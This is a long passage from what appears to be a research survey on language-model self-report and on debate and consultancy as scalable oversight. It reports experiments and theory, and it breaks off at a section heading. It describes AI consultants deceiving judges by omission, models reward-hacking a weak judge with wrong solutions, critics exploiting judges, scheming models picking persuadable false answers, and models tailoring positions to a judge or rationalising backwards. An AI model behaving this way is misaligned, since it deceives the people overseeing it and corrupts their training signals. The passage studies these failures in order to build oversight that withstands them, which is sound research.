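The results under open pressure are a reason not to read too much into a model's agreement. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. The message in that condition correctly stated which response the model had chosen, so being misled about their choice cannot explain why these models gave way.

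### Sticking to an answer labelled as its own

Some models treat an answer differently depending on whether the prompt presents it as theirs. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message let Gemma change its answer, usually after giving it advice from a fictional model with a stated accuracy. Gemma could see its first answer in half the runs, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

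Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of the runs where that answer was hidden but in only 13.1% of those where it was visible. Seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident in it, although a single letter with no reasoning provided no new evidence about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

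In a much easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it was not simply copying what it saw. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar preference in ratings, with models scoring their own earlier output higher than identical output credited to another model.

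Gemma's preference depended on whether an answer was labelled as its own, so it is not evidence that the model recognised its own work. Labelling an inserted answer as the model's own would presumably make the model more likely to keep it. The label did not stop Gemma from giving up an obviously wrong answer, but it did make a difference on the latitude question, where the model was less certain.

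### When there was no choice to remember

Sometimes a model can't recall a choice because it never made one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After a few more questions, the researcher asked which option each model had chosen. The answers were spread across all ten options.

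A model's state at this point depends only on the text it has processed, and the text was the same in every run. If *s* is that state and *q* is the later question, the option *n* comes from a random draw from

p(*n* | *s*, *q*).

Two runs that end in different options sample from the same earlier state *s*, so *s* cannot have contained a different choice in each run. The model makes the choice by generating the words "I chose 7".

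The models were reliable when a secret choice actually existed. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Another test asked for the value listed under the chosen option, and both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option and left that pick in the conversation, the model kept to it about 99% of the time.

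Likewise, a model asked why it had picked an option gave a reason that fitted whichever option the draw had produced. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, such as that the number was even, the model repeated that reason.

This is compatible with G. and Lindsey's finding that a model settles on a topic before it writes, because their model usually chose the same food in every run, so its state could favour that food from the start. A secret number that varies from run to run depends on the random draw. The model could truthfully explain why some options were more likely than others, but only chance explains why it gave 7 on one run and 3 on another. This is a reason to be wary of any explanation for an answer that would have been different on the next run. A model that wrote its choice in a private chain of thought would have a record to refer back to.

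### Does a model know itself better than an outsider?

Researchers also test models as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by comparing a model's account of itself with an outsider's guess. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have.

Binder, Chua and colleagues designed the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same examples. If the first model still predicts itself better, it must be using something the examples do not contain. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall.

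The models were poor at this before training, and even after it they failed on tasks with long answers, such as writing a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would say and then report a feature of that answer. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but they would not call it introspection in their stricter sense, because the model would be answering the question again without examining how it answers.

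That ability would still help with hints. A model that answered "Saturn" after reading the professor's remark could work out what it would have answered without the remark and report that the remark changed its answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on this task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A". The explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

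| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model reported in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that roughly half the answers changed. Qwen apparently had access to this information but had to learn to report it.

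The advantage may come from similarity rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, scored 77.0, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B itself at 76.2, while Qwen scored 70.3. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' predictions were and found no sign of introspection.

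The evidence from 2026 is divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that observers predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from other models' explanations of it, even when the other models were stronger. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations kept up with later changes in their behaviour, even though the training examples still described the old behaviour. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same pair that Li and colleagues used, to judge claims about how they would respond to altered prompts from real conversations. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other model predicted its own. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cites a finding that models are no better at guessing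 how much randomness went into their own output than into another model's.

The difference may come from what the models had to predict. In Li and colleagues' hint test, the answer is one letter, which a model might be able to work out internally as if the hint weren't there. A reply to an ordinary user is much longer, so a model may have to rely on general knowledge of how it tends to behave, which another model can learn from examples. This would fit with Binder and colleagues' models failing on long answers, but it does not easily explain the favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

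The predictions can still be useful without privileged access. Both models in *Would this change your answer?* became much better at judging the claims after training. Someone who wants to know whether a hint changed a model's answer could therefore use a second model trained on the first one's behavior, since the second model would not be justifying its own answer.

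## Judging debaters and consultants who are assigned an answer

In most debate and consultancy experiments, the researchers assign the answers and explain the rules to the judge, so the judge knows where the answers came from but has only the arguments to evaluate them.

When a model is assigned its answer, the judge can't learn anything from which side it takes. Suppose a consultant chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees will also be right 90% of the time, without reading the arguments. If a coin flip decides the consultant's side instead, the same judge will be right only half the time. Any accuracy above that must come from the arguments or from what the judge already knew.

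Researchers also want to test what happens when a capable speaker argues for something false, which a model that picks its own answers may rarely do. Irving and colleagues point out that human debaters may tell the truth just because they are inclined to, so in their experiments they assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. They reason that if the honest agent can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent that learns to play as well as possible will become honest.

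An assigned speaker's arguments are rationalizations even when the assigned answer is right, because the speaker was given the answer rather than reaching it through those arguments. These experiments therefore measure how often a judge can find the truth by listening to rationalizations, either from two opposing debaters or from a single consultant. They do not test whether a judge can recognize a rationalization, since the judge already knows that every argument is one.

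### Why an opponent might be enough

Debate is based on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This may be true because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph that two debaters could see and the judge could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat and that a green spot is its eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Bob needs another lie, and the argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

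The same narrowing can settle questions too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose Alice says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are up to 50 and how many are above it, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that range in half again, and after at most seven splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and check whether that number is prime. Counting the primes up to a trillion would take at most 40 splits.

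Irving and colleagues express this idea with a judge *H* who can only do quick calculations. When one model answers a question *q*, it needs a statement *x* that the judge accepts:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*).

When there is an opponent, the statement also has to survive every possible reply *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

Each further turn in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question the judge can settle. "AI safety via debate" proves that, with perfect play and enough turns, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by hearing two debaters. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge hears only one model, they can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

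The argument doesn't require either speaker to be sincere. Bob points to the false count because that is how he wins. Rewarding both speakers for seeming honest might make things worse, because they could then agree on the same lie. But the argument does require Bob to be able to find the false count, and the judge to recognise the mistake when Bob points to it.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the program's accuracy rose to 74.4%. It rose to 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, although the program then had to choose between two digits instead of ten.

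### When nobody can find the false step

Bob may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. In the paper's example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. To support her claim, she divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

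A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of Alice's claims must be false. Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Alice can divide any range he challenges again, and he will probably end up challenging one that really has no factors. He then loses even though he is right. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she can use this tactic with very little effort.

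In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If *p* is Bob's probability, her reward is proportional to

*a*(*z* − *p*),

where *a* is 1 if she says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says it is about right. In the last round, *z* is a human's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it comes from the probabilities Bob gives to the still smaller claims underneath, so Alice gains when his estimates are inconsistent.

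Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true but that they are not all true. If Alice picks one and says its probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows more about the claims than Bob does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot reliably improve on, using not much more computation than she does.

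The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on more assumptions. She has to know whether every smaller claim in her argument is true, and the argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most *ρε*, for some fairly small *ρ*.

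Suppose two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. But if an argument has 20 steps that must all hold, a 5% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion, and *ρ* is 20. The protocol rejects true arguments of this kind if Alice can't find a more stable version, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety.

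An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for an argument with *d* levels, which is 1/4,096 when *ρ* is 4 and there are five levels. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten. The theory also assumes the human's verdict on the smallest claims is correct. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

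### Arguing about a story the judge has not read

Early experiments gave the speakers an advantage by hiding information from the judge. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The judge saw a difficult question, two answers, the arguments and any short quotations the speakers chose to reveal. The software marked genuine quotations, so speakers could not invent them. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and debates used about two-thirds as much text as consultancies.

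Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, mainly by leaving things out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, though careful questioning did sometimes extract it. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, so the problem was their choice of passages rather than how much they quoted. A common reason debates went wrong was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which happened in 46% of those cases. Greater skill would presumably help debaters avoid that mistake, but it would also make consultants better at hiding evidence.

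When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. They were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Consultancy probably looked safe here because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could tell.

The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, on the same kind of story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This time debate had a clear advantage with both human and language-model judges.

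| Who argued and who judged | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | Close to guessing | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by language models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

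Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the speakers were, by changing the model and how many versions of each argument it wrote. The judge became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. A consultant who always convinced the judge would leave the judge at 50% accuracy, because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time. Only one of two debaters can win, so added skill can help the judge if it helps the debater with the right answer more, as it did in this experiment.

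This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it depends on the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater assigned the wrong answer could make up a different story.

### Is a consultant who is wrong half the time too easy to beat?

In other settings, the judge sees everything the speakers see but is less capable. Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in 2024, using nine tasks that included hidden articles, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for assigned answers, and four models of different strengths judged. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all nine tasks.

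Debate compared less favourably with a judge who heard no arguments. When the article was hidden, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but judges did better when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a similar criticism.

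Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a judge would be right with probability *a* alone, but simply accepts the consultant's answer a fraction *d* of the time. The judge's accuracy is then

*d* × ½ + (1 − *d*) × *a*.

A judge who is right 80% of the time alone and defers to the consultant half the time will be right only 65% of the time. Even a debate that taught this judge nothing would beat consultancy by 15 points, because the judge cannot defer to both debaters. This could explain the results when nothing was hidden, but not those of Khan and colleagues, whose judges did better with a consultant than alone and better still with a debate.

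Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested the complaint more directly, again with hidden stories. GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, so they trained it on human verdicts to correct this before using it as the judge. They also added "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer. The only difference from debate is that neither speaker sees or answers the other's arguments. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate.

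Most of debate's advantage in that experiment therefore came from hearing both sides, and little from rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. The complaint is largely right about the size of the advantage, but the judge still needs a second speaker. Even without replying to anything, the second consultant supplies the evidence that the first left out.

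The consultants' 50% error rate also directly affects the comparison with debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 60% of the time when the human consultant was wrong, which implies about 88% when the consultant was right, if the two cases were equally common. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time, the same judges would have been right about 85% of the time, roughly as often as after a debate. But they would still have accepted 40% of the false answers, and that figure matters more than overall accuracy if the aim is to train a model without rewarding falsehoods.

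Judges may not need the speakers to be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative protocol for resolving disagreements between two models. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, which were less accurate on their own than the models advising them. The judges were more accurate with the cooperative protocol than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Cooperation could still fail if both models had a reason to support the same falsehood.

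### Training models to win

These experiments mostly used existing models playing a role. Training models on the judge's verdicts, as the original proposal intended, could teach them either to argue well or to fool the judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, this way. It debated copies of itself, and they trained it to prefer the speeches that left the judge more confident in its side. In one debate about why a family in a story was travelling, one side quoted a plan to raise many children on a new planet, and the other quoted the grandfather's boast about a fortune.

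Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although the training did not use the correct answers. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate, even in double consultancy. This difference is a better argument for debate than the raw gap between the two methods, because it concerns what happens as the speakers improve.

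More recent work uses stronger models and lets the first speaker write its own solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model trained alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. They then added a critic whose reward increased with how often the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

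The critic always argues the same side, because it is rewarded for objecting even when the solution is right. In early trials, it learned that long critiques persuaded the judge, and it soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic that fools the judge is probably the default result without such limits. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which a critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, though the first model's accuracy still improved. An opponent's objections are rationalizations too, and a false refutation can mislead a weak judge as easily as a false claim can.

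### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, so that no reply could change the mind of a judge who already accepted a lie. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19, on which judges had prior opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Some judges accepted the scientific consensus and others were sceptical of it. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, though the benefit was larger for those who accepted the consensus. Among judges in that group who started and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and 9.9% after a debate.

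Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for assigned answers. Across several experiments, a total of 507 people judged arguments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic airliners. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. All the judges chose between two more specific statements before and after reading the arguments.

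Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement after debate is statistically significant. But judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. This supports the claim that debate can correct some false beliefs, but it doesn't show that the judges were reliable afterwards.

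More confident judges were more often right. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those who were at least 75% confident. When several people's verdicts were combined, with more weight given to the more confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Language models did less well as judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges were often right before hearing any arguments, so a persuasive case for the wrong answer could lower their accuracy more than a case for the right answer could raise it.

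The researchers also had difficulty assigning answers to current models. Developers train these models to be truthful, so the researchers expected that two debaters might drift towards the same position and merely word it differently. They therefore told each debater to stick to a general line, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. This gave the judge a more determined advocate for the false answer than the model might have been without the instruction.

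### Checking an advocate without an opponent

A judge who has only one advocate can ask for claims that are easy to check and ignore everything else. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies this idea to a person reviewing one model's answer. In its example, a model says a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against the fixed records of speakers and rooms. The model's eloquence doesn't affect whether a check passes. In two tests where one language model checked another's answers, the checker rejected most of the wrong answers that researchers had told the other model to defend.

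Random checks work better when errors are common. If one requirement in ten fails, 20 random checks will miss every failure about 12% of the time, but if one in a thousand fails, they will miss every failure 98% of the time. An opponent who had found the conflict could direct the judge to it.

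## Judging debaters and consultants who choose their answer

If a consultant chooses its own answer, the judge can learn from the choice as well as from the argument. How much the judge can learn from the choice depends on why the consultant made it. An honest consultant argues for the answer it rates most likely to be true, but one that optimizes only for the judge's approval argues for whichever answer it can make convincing. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, claims that even the second kind will choose the true answer if that answer is easier to argue for.

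### Rewarding a model for choosing what it can defend

Roger considers a model that knows more than its judge and may be scheming, meaning it cooperates only while doing so serves its own aims. He lets the model pick one of two answers and write a justification, though it may seem safer to give such a model no say in what it argues for. The judge reads the chosen answer and its justification and estimates the probability that the answer is right. That probability is the model's reward in training. After training, the user accepts the model's choice without consulting the judge.

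Let *c*(true) be how confident the judge would become after reading the model's best argument for the true answer, and *c*(false) the same for the false answer. A model that can estimate both and wants the reward will choose the true answer when

*c*(true) > *c*(false).

Suppose the model could make the judge 80% confident in Jupiter, the correct answer, or 60% confident in Saturn. Choosing Saturn to mislead the judge would earn the model less reward, so training should discourage that choice. If a coin flip assigned the answers instead, a judge who accepts anything above 50% would accept both arguments and be right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that an argument for the true answer should be more convincing than the one for Saturn.

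In Roger's first toy model, open consultancy even beats debate. The judge is very erratic. Suppose arguments for the true answer score 51 out of 100 on average and arguments for the false answer score 49, both with a standard deviation of 10. Roger assumes that the random parts of the two scores are independent, that the AI model cannot predict them, and that putting the arguments side by side changes neither score. In a debate, the true answer then gets the higher score only about 56% of the time. In assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts any score above 50 is right about 54% of the time. But because an open consultant cannot predict the random parts of the scores, its best policy is to choose the true answer every time, so the user always gets the right answer.

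This works because training averages out the judge's mistakes, though the model could need about 200 scores for each side before a two-point difference stood out clearly from the noise. The result also depends on the model being unable to predict the judge. If it could predict both scores, it would choose the side with the higher one and be right 56% of the time, the same as debate. A more capable model can presumably predict its judge better, so open consultancy may lose this advantage as models improve.

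Roger also suggests a way to average out the judge's mistakes while keeping an opponent. A designer could train a model to predict which side would win a debate, then use its prediction as the answer. But people could no longer follow how each decision came about.

### Reasoning before committing

Freedom to choose also changes what a model can usefully write. Suppose the answer depends on a long calculation whose result is hard to guess. If a debater with an assigned answer does the calculation in front of the judge, it has an even chance of proving itself wrong, so it does better to start from its answer and look for support. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose its answer, so the judge may be reading the reasoning that produced the answer, which a speaker with an assigned answer cannot offer.

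A designer who wants this benefit should let the consultant reason before it names an answer. Roger suggests that a judge could take it as a sign of good faith when a model starts a calculation whose outcome isn't obvious. But the reward depends only on how convincing the text is. A model could silently settle on an answer and then write a calculation that appears to discover it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards from the user's answer to the cosine question.

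Roger's scheme requires the judge to ignore that the model chose its answer. Suppose the consultant has been right 90% of the time, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its next answer. A poor argument, twice as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, only lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A judge who counts the consultant's record would therefore give a high reward to almost anything it wrote. If the judge started from even odds, the same argument would get a reward of 33%. Roger recommends training the judge on questions with known answers, using consultants whose sides the researchers assign at random. The user who later acts on the answer has no reason to ignore the consultant's record.

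### Is the truth more convincing without an opponent?

Akbir Khan, whose experiments with GPT-4-Turbo had favoured debate, replied in the discussion of Roger's post that *c*(true) may not be higher than *c*(false) when the judge hears only one side. For example, he said, a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is irrational might leave a judge who is not a mathematician 90% confident, but so might an argument that it is rational. In a debate, the judge's confidence in the two answers has to add up to 100%, and each debater can attack the other's proof. Khan therefore objected to treating an argument's power to convince as a fixed number, as Roger's toy model does, because it depends on whether anyone answers the argument.

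If the arguments for both answers are equally convincing, a scheming consultant can always choose the false answer without being less persuasive. An answer assigned at random would be right half the time. Roger responds that nobody should consult a model on such questions, since tossing a coin would do as well. But the judge would have to recognise those questions, and a judge who finds a false proof convincing may see no reason for doubt. Roger later conceded that the post may have overstated the case against assigned consultancy, and that with very smart models, open consultancy will probably do worse than debate, though it is unclear on which tasks this starts to matter.

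Later evidence gives Khan some support. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on a weaker judge's approval alone, which is close to Roger's scheme, the model's accuracy eventually fell. Arguing for the truth was apparently easier until the model became good at exploiting the judge.

A designer can check for this problem by having a model argue for both answers in separate runs and comparing the judge's confidence. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turn this comparison into a measure they call the agent score difference:

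ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

*p*(true) is the judge's confidence in the true answer after a model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the judge's confidence in the false answer after a model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. This difference is positive exactly when Roger's condition holds.

They prefer the score difference to the judge's accuracy because accuracy can be high without any oversight. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be just as accurate on them. But OpenTrust would give the model the same reward for a false answer as for a true one, so its score difference would be zero.

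Their own experiment used 100 such problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For practical reasons, they replaced the logarithms with a score equal to twice the difference between *p*(true) and *p*(false).

| Protocol | Score difference | Gap in the judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy with questions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
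| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

The truth had an average advantage in every protocol, but a small one in consultancy. Roger's ideal consultant would respond to any advantage it could detect. For less responsive models, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues estimate the chance of choosing the true answer as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−ASD/*β*)),

where a higher *β* means that the model responds less to rewards. With *β* set to 1, a model would choose the truth 57% to 59% of the time in consultancy and about 80% of the time in debate.

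Surprisingly, the judge did much worse when it could question the consultant than when it read a single argument. The researchers think the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. The consultants also had different instructions from the other speakers, which may explain some of the gap. The judge did only slightly better with debate than with no help, and the experiment was small. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues advise designers to look at the worst cases as well as the average, because a model might find the few questions on which lying benefits it.

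### When the judge hears the model's preferred answer

To set up open consultancy and open debate, Kenton and colleagues first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as the one it preferred. The model correctly answered 88% of the questions about articles that it could read but the judge could not, 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, and 71% of the questions with images.

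Judges tended to agree with the consultant whether the consultant's preferred answer was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the preferred answer, judges were somewhat less accurate when that answer was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide the benefit of giving the model an opponent. Suppose a model chooses the right answer on 84% of questions. In consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 83% of the time after consultancy and 81% after debate, so consultancy looks slightly better, though always accepting the model's answer would beat both at 84%. But if the verdicts are used as rewards, consultancy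 rewards a wrong answer on about 13 questions in every 100, and debate on about 6. A designer should report judges' accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong.

No model in this part of the study chose what to argue. Kenton and colleagues had already made consultants argue for both answers to every question, and they selected the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model preferred. The prompt told every consultant that it would be assigned an answer and that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The results show how judges respond to the case for a model's preferred answer, but not whether a model argues differently for an answer it reached itself, or which answer it would choose if it had to persuade a judge.

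Judges did worse with wrong answers that the model preferred than with wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average for the judge too, rather than because the model argues better for mistakes it believes.

### Chosen positions and believed positions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, come closer to separating choice from belief. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, then asked it again in different words. They dropped every question on which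 any model changed its position after the rewording, which left 145. They treated the models' consistent positions as their beliefs.

They then asked each model which position it wanted to defend to persuade a judge. Some prompts described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the position the judge seemed likely to hold, but they rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

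A model's free choice of answer is therefore poor evidence of what it believes if it knows the judge's preferences. Roger's scheme can work even if the model chooses an answer it doesn't believe, but only if the judge finds the truth more convincing, and a judge's prejudices may favour the false answer. It would be sensible to ask for the model's answer before mentioning a judge, and to tell the model as little as possible about who will read its argument.

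The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective rather than play the character in the description. In the consultancies, each model argued for the position it had selected and, in a separate run, for the other one. Consultants won more often when they argued for a position they believed, whether they had selected it or the researchers had assigned it. In the debates, all four models were also rated more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. When speakers took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 if both defended their beliefs, but it was much less persuasive overall because it did much worse with positions it did not hold.

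Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. Haiku tended to reach the same verdict on a question no matter who was arguing, with an average agreement of 78% in consultancy and about 85% in debate. One dilemma asks whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go. If Haiku and the four models all think not, the model arguing against the bribe is defending both its own belief and Haiku's. A better test would have two models with opposite beliefs argue for the same position on the same question.

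The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of choosing itself. When a model selected a position it did not believe, it usually did so because the description of the judge favoured that position, so selected and assigned positions differed in other ways. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice of position affects a model's chance of winning.

The researchers then had GPT-5 compare arguments that a single model had written for each side, without telling GPT-5 which side that model believed. GPT-5 generally rated the arguments for the side the model did not believe as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether this applies to models. Another possible explanation is that an unpopular position needs more evidence.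 In either case, a judge should not treat a clear, well-supported argument as a sign that the speaker believes it, and a designer should not reward models for clarity and evidence as a substitute for truth.

Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment could not test whether judges got closer to the truth. Even if believing an answer makes a model more persuasive, that helps judges only when the answer is correct. An open consultant that believed a wrong answer would have the same advantage, with no opponent to argue against it.

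### Judges who expect the consultant to be right

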